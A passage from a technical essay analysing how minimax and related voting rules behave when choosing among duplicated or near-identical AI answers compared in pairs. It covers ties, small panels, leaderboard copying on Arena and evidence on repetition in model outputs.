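A system could also have judges score each answer separately, then count each judge's vote for the answer they scored higher. A single judge's votes could then never form a loop, because scores always have a consistent order. Many near-duplicates would tie, which would hide some real differences in quality along with the false ones.

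Adding a tie option to a direct comparison isn't enough by itself. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it increased both position bias and the number of loops. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) found that ties depended on position, and that the pattern changed when the prompt included a prior expectation about which position was better. Comparing the answers in both orders checks for a position effect directly, without relying on the judge to recognize that it has no preference, as a tie option does.

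Human raters may well call ties between near-identical answers more often than AI judges do, but none of these studies reports the human rate.

### Winning votes and margins when ties are allowed

Winning votes and margins can disagree once raters may call a tie, and near-identical answers are where we would expect the most ties.

Suppose 100 raters vote on each pair of answers, with a new group for every pair. Three near-identical answers beat one another in a loop, each time by 15 to 5 with 80 ties. A different answer loses to each of the three by 54 to 46, with no ties.

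| Votes for row over column | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | – | 15 | 5 | 54 |
| Copy 2 | 5 | – | 15 | 54 |
| Copy 3 | 15 | 5 | – | 54 |
| Rival | 46 | 46 | 46 | – |
| **Worst defeat by winning votes** | **15** | **15** | **15** | **54** |
| **Worst defeat by margin** | **10** | **10** | **10** | **8** |

Minimax picks the rival if defeats are measured by margin, because the rival lost by eight votes and each copy lost to another copy by ten. It picks a copy if defeats are measured by winning votes, because only 15 raters opposed each copy in its worst defeat, while 54 opposed the rival. The second result seems better because most raters prefer any of the copies to the rival, and four out of five see no difference between the copies.

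The example needs a new group of raters for each pair because a single group of 100 with consistent rankings couldn't produce it. Across a loop of three defeats, such a group can cast at most twice as many votes for the winners as for the losers, but the ratio in a 15–5 defeat is three to one. The group could produce a loop of 20–10 defeats with 70 ties in each pair, and the two versions would still disagree in the same way.

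With n raters, t ties and a margin of m, the number of winning votes is:

winning votes = (n − t + m)/2

Each additional tie therefore reduces a defeat's winning votes by half a vote without changing the margin. If at least half the raters call a tie on every pair of copies, no defeat between copies can have more than half the votes behind it. A rival that loses to a copy in a comparison without ties has more than half the votes against it, so it can't win under winning votes as long as no outsider beats the copies. Margins don't guarantee this, because the rival may have lost by only a vote or two.

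Forcing raters to choose weakens this protection. If the 80 undecided raters split evenly on each pair of copies, the 15–5 defeats become 55–45. The copies then have 55 votes against them and the rival has 54, so the rival wins under both versions. If each undecided rater chose at random instead, the rival would win outright about 16% of the time. A system that uses winning votes should therefore allow and record ties.

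### When an answer benefits from ties

Winning votes can also make a poor answer look strong when raters often call its comparisons ties. Suppose answers A, B and C beat one another in a loop, each by 55 to 45. A fourth answer, V, is so vague that 65 of the 100 raters call a tie when they compare it with any of the others. Another 30 prefer the other answer, and five prefer V.

V loses to every other answer by 30 votes to 5. The winning-votes version of minimax still picks V, because it counts only the votes against an answer in its worst defeat, and V has 30 while A, B and C each have 55. The margins version counts the difference in votes, so V comes last with a defeat of 25, and A, B and C tie for first with defeats of 10. An answer that loses to every other can win under minimax only when the pool has no Condorcet winner, but those are also the pools in which duplicates can do damage.

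The guarantee for copies also fails if raters often call a tie between the copies and the rival. Suppose the rival loses to each copy by 14 to 10 with 76 ties, while each copy loses to another copy by 15 to 5. The rival then has fewer votes against it than the copies do, and it wins under both versions. Counting conflicting verdicts as ties makes this more likely, because close contests between different answers can also produce conflicts.

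The better version of minimax depends on where ties occur. Winning votes are safer if most ties are between copies and raters usually have a clear preference between different answers. Margins are safer if certain answers often tie because they are vague or hard to check. A system can check where ties occur by comparing the tie rate within groups of similar answers with the rate between groups.

### When pairs receive different numbers of votes

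Raw vote counts mislead when some pairs receive more votes than others. Suppose a system collects extra votes on the leading answers, which are three copies of one explanation. Each pair of copies gets 60 votes, and the copies beat one another in a loop, each time 35 to 25. Only 20 votes compare a rival with each copy, and the rival loses 14 to 6 every time.

The rival wins by raw counts, with 14 votes against it and 35 against each copy. It also wins by margin, because it lost by eight votes and each copy lost to another copy by ten. As a share of the votes, though, the rival's defeats are heavier, at 70% compared with 58%. Counts and margins make the defeats between copies look more serious than they are because more votes were cast in those comparisons.

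Unequal counts can also arise by accident. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's verdicts were unreadable because the judge didn't follow the required format. If such failures are more common on some pairs than others, the pairs end up with different totals.

Dividing by the number of votes on each pair corrects for this, but the total should include ties. In the earlier example with 100 raters, an answer that loses 15–5 with 80 ties has 15% of all votes against it, but 75% of the votes that picked a side. Leaving out the ties would make this count as a larger defeat than the rival's 54–46 loss, and the rival would win again.

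Vote shares are also unreliable when a pair has very few votes. A single vote gives a 100% defeat, which counts as larger than a 90-to-10 defeat. It is simpler to give every pair the same number of votes from the start and repeat any comparison that doesn't produce a readable verdict.

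## When each pair receives only a few votes

Giving every pair the same number of votes makes defeats comparable, but that number is often small. An AI judge may see each pair only once, and a human panel may have five members. Chance then decides many comparisons between near-identical answers, which can help or hurt the answer that was copied.

### One judge and one vote per pair

If one judge votes once on each pair, every defeat is 1–0, so every beaten answer has a score of 1. Minimax picks the unbeaten answer if there is one. Otherwise the whole pool ties, including answers that lost nearly every comparison.

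Suppose a pool contains k copies of the best answer and 40 other answers. The judge always prefers a copy to any of the others, but tosses a coin between two copies. A given copy wins all its comparisons with other copies with probability 1/2^(k−1). At most one copy can do this, so we can add the chances together:

chance that some copy is unbeaten = k/2^(k−1)

| Copies of the best answer | Chance that one is unbeaten | Chance that a copy wins if ties go to a random answer |
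|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 77% |
| 5 | 31% | 39% |
| 10 | 2% | 22% |
| 20 | Almost 0% | 33% |
| 40 | Almost 0% | 50% |

The best answer is certain to win when the pool contains only one version of it, but with ten copies in a pool of 50, the system returns a worse answer 78% of the time. With more copies, the best answer's chance of winning rises again, but only because the copies make up a larger share of the lottery.

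The calculation assumes the coin tosses are independent, which rules out a judge that always picks the first-listed copy. It also assumes the judge never makes a mistake about the other answers. If a judge has a 5% chance of error on each pair, a single best answer stays unbeaten 63% of the time in a pool of ten and only 8% in a pool of 50.

Saile and Suksompong (2018), in *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments*, studied the same rule under the name COND. It returns the unbeaten option, or every option if none is unbeaten. They let the odds vary from pair to pair but required every option to have at least a small chance, p, of beating any other. If p shrinks more slowly than 1/n as the number of options, n, grows, COND almost always returns every option.

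One of their simulations resembles a pool of near-duplicates. The options have a true order of quality, and the better option in a pair is more likely to win the further apart the two are in that order, so neighbors are close to 50–50. Even when the best option was certain to beat the worst, large pools usually ended in a complete tie.

Extra votes help if they are independent. If each pair gets five votes and each vote has a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong on about one pair in 900, and the best of 50 answers stays unbeaten 94% of the time. Five calls to the same AI judge will help much less, because most repeated calls return the same verdict.

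### Breaking the tie

Tideman warned that choosing at random among tied answers "would reward the nomination of clones". If three answers tie and one of them has a copy that also ties, that answer and its copy together have two chances in four of winning, instead of one in three. The rule that exact copies never help applies to the scores, not to a random choice among tied answers.

Tideman proposes picking a voter at random and choosing the tied candidate that voter ranks highest. Copies then gain nothing, because a voter who prefers an outsider to one copy prefers it to all of them. Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues note in *Ties Matter* (2013) that the Debian software project and Wikimedia use this method as part of another voting rule.

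The remedy needs raters who have compared all the tied answers and whose choices form a ranking. It cannot be used with a single judge whose votes form a cycle, or with a panel whose members each saw only a few of the pairs, because neither has a favorite to use.

Darlington (2016), in *Minimax Is the Best Electoral System After All*, proposed a tie-break that uses only the table of votes. It compares the tied candidates' second-worst results, then their third-worst, and so on until one is ahead. With one vote per pair, this picks the answer with the fewest defeats. In the pool of 50, a copy always wins, because each of the ten copies loses at most nine comparisons and every other answer loses at least ten.

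Minimax often produced ties in Darlington's simulated elections. Among 1,000 elections with four candidates, 75 voters and no Condorcet winner, 386 ended in a tie. With 35 voters, 544 did. Darlington's tie-break left only 679 ties in 100,000 elections with 75 voters. Its results also seemed sensible. When they differed from an arbitrary pick, the tie-break's candidate was closer to the center of the voters in 3,468 of 5,486 cases.

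A more obvious tie-break is to choose whichever tied candidate won their head-to-head contest. This did worse than chance, picking the more central candidate in 4,229 of 10,000 ties. It is unclear whether either result applies to AI answers, because they have no equivalent of a political center.

Counting further defeats isn't fully independent of clones either. Suppose one judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so all three tie. A copy of B then joins and loses to B. C now has two defeats, one from each version of B, while A and B have one each. Copying B removes C from the tie and raises B's chance of winning from one in three to one in two.

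*How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?* (2020) proves for many common voting rules that, with a fixed number of options, the chance of a tie is either zero or shrinks towards zero as voters are added. Those rules include maximin, which is equivalent to minimax when rankings have no ties. The result gives little reason to expect ties to be rare in a system with many answers and only five votes per pair.

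### Five raters, and a rival that most of them reject

Darlington doubts that clones are a real problem for minimax. In Tideman's example, the clones beat one another by wide margins. Darlington argues that if voters saw the candidates as nearly identical, no clone would beat another by anything like 2 to 1.

That objection is strong with thousands of voters, but not with five raters. If each rater tosses a coin between two identical answers, there is a 37.5% chance of a 4–1 or 5–0 split.

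Suppose three of five raters prefer one explanation of inflation and two prefer a rival. Their preference doesn't depend on the wording, so the rival loses 3–2 to every copy of the leading explanation. Each rater chooses between two copies by coin toss, independently for every pair. Any other answers in the pool do too badly to affect the result.

The rival's worst defeat has three votes behind it. It wins outright if every copy loses to some other copy by at least 4–1. For a given copy and a given opponent, that happens with probability 6/32, or about 19%. If we treat the copies as independent, the chance that it happens to all of them is:

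chance of an outright win for the rival ≈ [1 − (26/32)^(k−1)]^k

This gives 19% for ten copies and 93% for 30. The copies aren't quite independent, because two copies can't both lose the same comparison. Allowing for that lowers the figure for ten copies to 17% and barely changes the figure for 30. The table uses the exact calculation.

| Copies of the leading answer | Rival wins outright | Rival wins, including ties broken at random |
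|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 4% | 26% |
| 10 | 17% | 48% |
| 20 | 67% | 83% |
| 30 | 93% | 96% |

Ties matter more than outright wins when there are only a few copies. With ten copies, the rival shares first place in 81% of pools, because at least one copy has a worst defeat of exactly 3–2 and no copy is unbeaten. The leading explanation would be certain to win if it had a single version, but with ten copies it wins about half the time.

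Picking a random rater to break the tie hardly changes this. Two of the five raters prefer the rival, so it wins 40% of ties and 49% of pools overall. Tideman's remedy stops copies from getting extra chances in the tie-break, but it doesn't keep the rival out of the tie.

Breaking ties by comparing further defeats works much better. The rival has ten 3–2 defeats, one against each copy. A copy that ties with it has at most nine such defeats and no larger ones, so the copy wins every tie. The rival then wins only the 17% of pools in which it doesn't need a tie-break.

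These figures depend on how the raters behave. If each rater ranks the copies in a consistent order, even a random one, the limit on loops applies and the rival can't win outright against fewer than five copies. If most raters agree on which copy is best, that copy is likely to win. The danger is greatest when raters judge one pair at a time, see no real difference between the copies, and have to choose anyway.

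The rival also needs substantial support. If it loses 4–1 to every copy, it wins outright only if every copy loses some comparison 5–0. The chance of that is less than one in a million with ten copies and about 1% with 100.

More raters help for a similar reason. Votes between near-duplicates are like coin tosses, so they tend towards an even split as the panel grows, while a real preference between explanations keeps the same percentage split. When 25 raters prefer the leading explanation by 15 to 10, the same 60–40 split, the rival's chance of an outright win against ten copies falls from 17% to about 1%.

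### When chance favors the copied answer

So far, the copies have all performed identically against the rival. If chance also affects those comparisons, each copy has a separate opportunity to do well.

In the simplest case, every answer in the pool is equally good and every vote is an independent coin toss. No answer has an advantage, so if ties go to a random answer, k copies in a pool of N win k/N of the time. One copy among 40 other answers wins 2.4% of the time, and ten copies among the same 40 win 20%. More votes don't remove the effect, because the votes contain no information about quality.

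Even a larger panel may not produce a clear winner in such a pool. In Darlington's simulations with 75 voters and random ratings, 81% of elections with 40 candidates had no Condorcet winner, compared with 26% of those with five.

Copies of a slightly worse answer can also put a better one at risk of defeat. Suppose each pair gets five independent votes, and each vote has a 40% chance of going to the worse answer. The better answer stays unbeaten 68% of the time against one copy and 2% against ten.

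The better answer can lose to a copy and still win overall, because the copies also defeat one another. If each vote between two copies is a coin toss and ties are broken at random, the better answer wins about 28% of the time against ten copies. That is three times its share of the pool, but far below its 68% against a single copy.

More votes do help in this case. With 101 votes per pair and the same 40% chance, the better answer loses to none of the ten copies about 80% of the time.

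### Which effect is stronger

Whether copying helps depends largely on how certain the copied answer was to win. Copying can only hurt an answer that was sure to win, because it doesn't need the extra chances and its copies may defeat one another. Those defeats do little harm if the answer was likely to lose anyway.

In a small example, one answer faces one rival, each pair receives a single vote, and ties are broken at random. We then replace the answer with three copies. A coin toss decides each vote between two copies, and each copy's vote against the rival is independent.

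| Chance of beating the rival in one vote | Chance of winning with one version | Chance of winning with three versions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 92% |
| 100% | 100% | 94% |

Copying helps unless the answer already had more than a 92% chance. This threshold applies only to this example because it depends on the number of rivals, the number of votes per pair and the tie-break.

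The effect of copying also depends on where the randomness in the votes comes from. If the judges have firm views about the two explanations, even a small panel will vote the same way on every copy. The result for exact copies then applies, and copying an explanation can only hurt its chances, except through the random tie-break. If the judges instead vote almost at random on each new comparison, each copy gives the explanation another chance to win by luck.

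We can tell these cases apart by comparing how each copy did against the same outsider. Nearly identical results suggest firm preferences. If some copies beat the outsider easily and others lose badly, chance had a large effect on the results, and the best copy's record is probably partly luck.

### Extra entries on model leaderboards

The closest evidence from real AI comparisons concerns whole models rather than answers to one prompt, and it doesn't test minimax. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena ranks the models with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses.

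Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, asked whether a company can improve its best ranking by submitting copies of the same model. They identify two effects:

- **The lottery-ticket effect.** Each copy collects its own votes, so the company gets another chance at a lucky score.
- **The new-competitor effect.** Every other model now has to face the copy as well, which can raise or lower their scores and those of the company's existing entries.

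The lottery-ticket effect always helps the company. The new-competitor effect can help or hurt it, but Hays and colleagues prove that this effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair.

The main theorem applies when a model has a real chance of coming first on leaderboards its company cares about, and there is also a real chance that none of the company's models will. With enough models and enough votes per pair, submitting one more copy of that model then increases the company's expected benefit. If the existing entries come first with probability q and the copy would do so with probability p, the company's chance with both is at least about p + q − pq, a gain of at least about p(1 − q).

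The theorem requires many votes to keep the new-competitor effect small, even though luck matters less as votes accumulate. It also requires the outcome to be uncertain, which with many votes means that the leading models must be very close in quality. If one model is clearly best, more votes eventually remove both the uncertainty and the reason to copy.

The theorem also makes assumptions that favor Arena's method. All voters share the same underlying preferences, the Bradley–Terry model describes their votes correctly, and every pair receives the same number of votes. Even under these assumptions, submitting copies raises a company's chance of coming first. In the extreme case, n companies each have one equally good model, and one of them submits k copies. Its chance rises from 1/n to k/(k + n − 1), which is its share of the entries, as with equally good answers under minimax.

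To estimate the size of the effect, Hays and colleagues treated Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as the models' true strengths. They added between one and five copies of a model, simulated votes on every pair, and recorded the best rank any copy reached. Some models rose seven or more places with a single extra copy, and further copies brought smaller gains.

The largest gains came on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and conversations with several turns, where some models gained around eight places on average. These leaderboards had fewer than 30 votes per pair, and many of their models had similar scores. Gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes. The very best and very worst models gained almost nothing.

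The lottery-ticket effect should carry over to minimax, because it requires only that each copy receive separate random votes. The new-competitor effect is harder to carry over. A Bradley–Terry score combines results against the whole field, so one more opponent usually changes it little, but a minimax score depends on a single comparison, so one heavy loss to a new copy can determine it. In the five-rater example, nine extra copies could therefore reduce the leading explanation's chance of winning from certain to roughly even.

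Hays and colleagues also propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each company ranks its own models when it submits them. The leaderboard estimates scores as usual, then lowers the score of any model that outscores one its company ranked above it.

Suppose a company submits two identical models and ranks the first one higher. If the first scores 1,060 and the second 1,075, the second's score drops to 1,060. If the first scores 1,075 and the second 1,060, neither score changes. The company's best score is always the first model's score, so submitting the second doesn't give it another chance at a higher one. This works without identifying which models are copies.

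In simulations where companies ranked their models correctly, copying brought almost no gain on average, although a few models still rose by up to two places. The overall ranking also became more accurate. Errors in the companies' rankings reduced this benefit and, when large enough, reversed it.

A company may also have a reason to rank its models dishonestly. If its second-best model could win a separate leaderboard for open-weight models, an unlucky score for its best model might lower the second model's score. Hays and colleagues offer a version that applies the correction separately within each leaderboard, which removes this incentive when each model is submitted once. Another version ignores the company's ranking wherever the votes clearly separate two models. A company could still cheat by submitting copies one after another and placing each new one at the top of its list.

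The method would be of little use for choosing among several answers from one model. All the answers would have the same "company", so the one it ranked first would win every time, whatever the raters thought.

### Two identical models with different scores

In March 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B to Arena's real leaderboard without telling Arena that they were the same (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025). One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, finished 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

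Singh and colleagues presented the first result as a conservative estimate of what a company gains by testing several versions and publishing only the best. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site's operators replied that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was within the expected noise. (They gave the lower score as 1,054.)

Both sides have a point. If the intervals that Singh and colleagues report are 95% intervals and the two errors are independent, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time, so a gap that large is no sign of a fault in the scoring. But a company that enters a model twice and keeps the better score exploits this ordinary noise. With errors of this size, the better of two identical entries would score about six points too high on average.

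The two sides also disagree about how much a company could gain from many entries. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. LMArena objected that this figure depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. A leaderboard can keep collecting votes after a lucky start, but a system choosing an answer to one prompt usually stops after the first round.

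Arena now gives each model a unique rank and a range of ranks that its confidence interval allows, and treats models with overlapping ranges as tied. *The Leaderboard Lottery* goes further and replaces the single winner with a set of models that could plausibly be the best. On six leaderboard tasks built from benchmark data, those sets contained 8 to 35 models. A system that must show the user one answer can't return a set, but it could use the set to decide which pairs need more votes before it chooses.

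## How often pools contain duplicates, and which systems compare them in pairs

Except in very close contests, duplicates can keep an answer from winning under minimax only if the pool contains at least three versions of it and the system compares those versions with one another. Language models often produce three or more versions of the same answer, but fewer systems compare them with one another, because comparing every pair in a pool requires many comparisons.

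### Repetition on open-ended prompts

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) measured repetition in 20 models. They wrote 100 prompts with many acceptable answers, such as requests for a riddle or for the best car to buy, and selected 1,000 more from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answered every prompt ten times without seeing its earlier answers, at a randomness setting higher than most services use by default.

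Two answers counted as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore counted as the same answer. The researchers labeled 1,100 pairs by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79% of the other 100.

By this measure, 12 of the 20 models averaged fewer than three distinct answers in ten attempts. Larger models tended to repeat answers more. The smallest Gemma 2 model averaged 5.66 distinct answers and the largest 3.03.

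These averages also show how often a pool of ten must contain three versions of the same answer. Four distinct answers with two versions each would make only eight, so ten samples with four or fewer distinct answers always include a group of three. Every prompt yields at least one distinct answer, and a prompt that yields five or more exceeds that minimum by at least four. Therefore:

share of prompts with five or more distinct answers ≤ (average − 1)/4

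On all the other prompts, some answer has at least three versions.

| Model | Average distinct answers in ten | Prompts where some answer has three or more versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | At least 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | At least 53% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | At least 45% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | No guaranteed minimum |

The true shares are probably higher, because ten samples can contain five distinct answers and still include three versions of the same answer. The classifier's errors make these figures approximate, and the models are about two years old.

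*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) points out that NoveltyBench prompts are deliberately simple and often produce short answers with little room to vary. A model asked ten times for a capital city in Africa may give the same word each time, and software can merge identical answers before anyone compares them. This criticism seems to apply more to the 100 handwritten prompts than to the 1,000 from real conversations.

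Sampling from several models may not remove the duplicates. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that, across a large collection of open-ended prompts, models repeat themselves and resemble one another. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes much of this evidence. The original study's main example was the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", whose answers it said fell into two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this in several ways, including labeling what each answer compared time to, and every check contradicted it.

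Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline in the original study, which compared the similarity of answers to one prompt with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts. Two explanations of inflation will resemble each other more than either resembles a poem about the sea, even if the explanations disagree. Schaeffer and colleagues found that much of the reported similarity came from answering the same prompt. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this, and they leave open whether the wider effect is real. The stricter baseline, which allows for the shared prompt, is more useful here because answers that share only a topic don't behave like copies in a vote.

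Developers can reduce repetition when they generate the pool. Zhang and colleagues got more varied answers by keeping a model's earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably increased variety.

None of these measurements tests for clone sets directly. A direct test would have raters compare each member of a group with the same answers outside the group.

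### Problems with one correct answer

When a problem has one correct final answer, repeated answers are almost unavoidable. If eight samples answer a question with four options, at least three will choose the same option unless each option is chosen exactly twice.

Two solutions that reach the same option can still look different to a judge, because the judge also reads the reasoning. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, tested this on 713 pools in which correct answers were in the minority. When an AI judge saw each answer with its reasoning, it ranked a random correct candidate above a random wrong one 68.4% of the time, compared with about 65% when it saw only the answer or only the reasoning. When the researchers swapped the reasoning between candidates, the figure fell to 48.2%, about chance. A sound solution and a lucky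 guess with the same final answer are therefore a poor fit for a clone set.

The most repeated answer may also be wrong. In a separate experiment, Ji and colleagues had groups of five AI agents answer 2,450 medical questions. In one arrangement, the agents read one another's answers and revised their own before a judge chose the final answer. On questions where the most common first answer was wrong and a less common one was right, the group gave the most common answer 73% of the time. On such questions, a rule that sometimes makes a duplicated answer lose could improve the result.

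### Systems that compare the samples

Several recent systems use pairwise comparisons to choose among samples, but most don't run a full round robin. Guan and Du (2026) use a knockout tournament in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*. Their system samples eight answers, pairs them off and advances the winner of each match, so seven matches decide the result. In each match, a panel of AI judges compares the two answers, and each judge considers one aspect, such as logical soundness or factual accuracy.

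A judge may state no preference. Each judge also sees the pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts conflict, the system assigns its vote at random. This is questionable for near-duplicates, where conflicts are likely. If developers used these votes in minimax, the random ones could create large defeats between near-duplicates. Recording each conflict as a tie would avoid this.

Guan and Du compared the system with choosing the most common final answer, using a trained scoring model, and having the same judges approve or reject each answer separately. They tested three models on five tasks, and the system did best in 14 of the 15 combinations. With GPT-5.2 on AIME, a mathematics competition, the tournament chose a correct answer 82.67% of the time, compared with 66% for the most common answer.

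Much of this gain came from varying the judges' instructions. The AIME score fell to 69.33% when five calls to one general-purpose judge replaced the five specialized judges. A single call scored 66.67%, so the four extra calls added less than three points. This fits the earlier evidence that repeated calls to one judge are far from independent.

Guan and Du also ran a full round robin on 300 chess problems, in which the model had to complete a legal move. They picked the answer that won the most matches, a method known as Copeland's rule. It was right on 75.67% of the problems, compared with 70% for the knockout. The pool contained a correct answer on only 80% of the problems, so no rule could have scored higher than 80%. Guan and Du conclude that the knockout captures most of the information in the comparisons. However, the round robin closed more than half of the gap between the knockout's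 score and that limit, which is a substantial gain if there is enough compute for the extra matches.

The judges' verdicts did contain loops. Depending on the judge and the aspect, 89% to 98% of sets of three answers had consistent preferences. Eight answers form 56 such sets, so a single judge would be inconsistent on roughly one to six of them in an average pool. The results don't show how many of the inconsistent sets contained near-duplicates, or how many loops would remain after adding the judges' votes together.

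The choice of rule often matters less than the quality of the pool. With 16 candidates per problem, the tournament failed to select an available correct answer on 0% to 14% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. With GPT-5.2 on HMMT, another mathematics competition, no candidate was correct on 57% of problems. The tournament missed an available correct answer on only 1.1%, and better handling of duplicates could have helped only on those problems.

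### Ranking the whole pool at once

A judge can also rank the whole pool in a single call. Ji and colleagues tested this on 81,390 stored pools of eight answers, drawn from 16,278 questions. The most common answer was right 63.82% of the time, and the judge's top-ranked answer was right 69.04%. Combining the two methods did best, at almost 71%.

The combined method weights each candidate by its rank, then adds up the weights of candidates with the same final answer. In one version, the weights from first place to last are 64, 49, 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. If the top two candidates give the correct answer and the other six share a wrong one, the correct answer wins with 64 + 49 = 113 points to 91.

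The result suggests that an answer is more likely to be right if a model reaches it in several separate attempts, at least on questions the model can handle. Minimax doesn't use repetition as evidence, because exact copies never improve an answer's score. A rule that satisfies independence of clones couldn't use it either.

Repetition becomes more useful evidence as the pool grows. With two candidates, the judge's top choice was right 13.5 percentage points more often than the most common answer. With 16, the two methods were about equally accurate. The judge's advantage came mostly from pools in which fewer than a quarter of the candidates were correct. In pools with a larger share of correct candidates, the most common answer did better, by 4 points with six candidates and 8 points with 16.

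The judge was also unreliable on the questions with the fewest correct samples, where it ranked correct candidates below wrong ones more often than above them. These questions are probably hard, with wrong solutions that are more convincing. So neither counting repeated answers nor asking a judge reliably helps when a model keeps making the same mistake.

A single ranking of the pool can't contain a loop, even among duplicates. If Ji and colleagues had converted each ranking into 28 pairwise verdicts and applied minimax, it would have picked the judge's top answer. Duplicates could still influence how the judge ranked the answers.

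### The cost of a full round robin

A knockout among eight answers takes seven matches, while a round robin takes 28. If five judges each judge every match in both orders, the knockout takes 70 judge calls and the round robin takes 280. With 128 answers, a round robin has 8,128 pairs, so even a single judge needs 16,256 calls to compare them all in both orders.

Hua, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compare to Correct*, handle pools of this size by comparing stored confidence scores instead of asking a judge to read each pair. Each solution's score is usually calculated from the probabilities the model gave its own words. The system groups solutions by their final answer, then compares scores between groups. With 128 samples, this requires at most 8,128 comparisons. The calculation typically took less than 0.11 milliseconds per question because the scores already existed.

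The system combines these comparisons with the number of solutions supporting each answer:

final score = number of supporting solutions × e^(comparison score)

The comparison score ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose 18 solutions support answer A and 14 support B, but B's solutions usually have higher confidence, so B's comparison score is 0.4 and A's is −0.4. The final scores are about 12.1 for A and 20.9 for B, so B wins. Across 33 combinations of model and benchmark, this method was on average about two percentage points more accurate than the voting methods it modified.

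The system merges matching final answers before comparing answers in pairs, so they can't defeat one another. This works well in mathematics, where software can usually check whether two final answers are the same, but explanations of inflation have no final answer to match.

Full round robins in which an AI judge reads both answers seem most practical for small pools. The translation system described earlier also stopped at eight versions. A pool of eight can easily contain three or more near-duplicates and a rival, but not the 10 or 20 copies that did the most damage in the five-rater example.

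### Where minimax itself appears

Hua and colleagues' default comparison score is an average that gives more weight to comparisons against popular answers. As one alternative, they also tested Maximin, which is closely related to minimax and scores each answer by its worst result against any other answer. The table shows the average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks when each rule modifies a simple count of matching answers.

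| Rule for the comparison score | InternLM2 1.8B | InternLM2 7B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, count only | 17.90% | 29.42% | 33.11% |
| Average weighted by popularity | 20.47% | 33.08% | 33.80% |
| Plain average | 19.98% | 32.46% | 33.66% |
| Copeland | 20.68% | 32.52% | 33.78% |
| Maximin | 19.03% | 31.17% | 33.25% |

Maximin did better than the simple count but worse than the other three rules. The researchers repeated the test with three more elaborate ways of counting, and Maximin came last among the four rules in 11 of the 12 averages.

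One likely reason is that a single rare answer can determine the worst result of every other answer. If one stray solution has the highest confidence score in the pool, its answer beats every other answer completely. The others then all get a Maximin score of −1, however well they did in their other comparisons, and only their number of supporters separates them. An average would still reflect their other results.

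This is the closest of these tests to using minimax on answers to one prompt, but Hua and colleagues compared confidence scores instead of judges' votes, combined Maximin with a count of supporters, and merged matching answers beforehand. The results suggest that relying on one worst comparison can waste information, but they don't show what minimax does with near-duplicates.

*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* used minimax, but to rank models, with benchmark questions as the voters. Each of the 20 models attempted every question 80 times, and each question counted as a vote for whichever model in a pair had solved it more often. The study tested both margins and winning votes, and for each it either ignored ties or gave each model half a vote.

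Three of these four versions always matched a ranking by average accuracy equally well. This is expected because splitting ties leaves the margins unchanged and gives every pair the same total, so winning votes and margins give the same result. Only the version that counts winning votes and ignores ties can differ, and that is the version of minimax defined at the start.

The next table shows the agreement, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

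| Benchmark | Winning votes, ties ignored | The other three versions |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| HMMT 2025 | At least 0.85 | 0.83 |
| BrUMO 2025 | At least 0.85 | 0.81 |
| All four together | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The other ranking methods averaged between 0.93 and 0.96, so minimax was among the rules that agreed least with average accuracy. Some versions of minimax were also unstable. The least stable version's ranking from one attempt per question had an agreement of 0.77 with its ranking from 80 attempts, compared with 0.89 for the most stable method in the study.

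These results are a weak argument against using minimax to choose one answer. The rule is designed to pick a winner, and the order of the other 19 models is irrelevant to that. Average accuracy is also a different goal from finding the option with the smallest worst defeat. The instability is more relevant, because a rule that depends on one comparison is likely to be sensitive to noise whenever there are few votes.

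These studies show that pools often contain the necessary duplicates and that judges' preferences sometimes form loops. None of them tests minimax on pools with duplicated answers, so they don't show how often duplicates and loops together change the minimax winner.

### Accidental and deliberate copies

When a developer samples every answer from its own model, nobody gains if one version wins instead of another. Duplicates are then an accident of sampling, and the developer can remove them or ask the model for something different.

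Suppose instead that an app sends each question to models from several companies and shows the user only the winning reply. A company may earn money or attract customers when its reply is shown, so it has a reason to care how many similar replies are in the pool.

Under minimax, a company with a secure win can put it at risk by submitting copies of its own reply, but copies can also help when the votes are few and noisy. The company with the second-best reply may gain more from copies of the best reply than from copies of its own.

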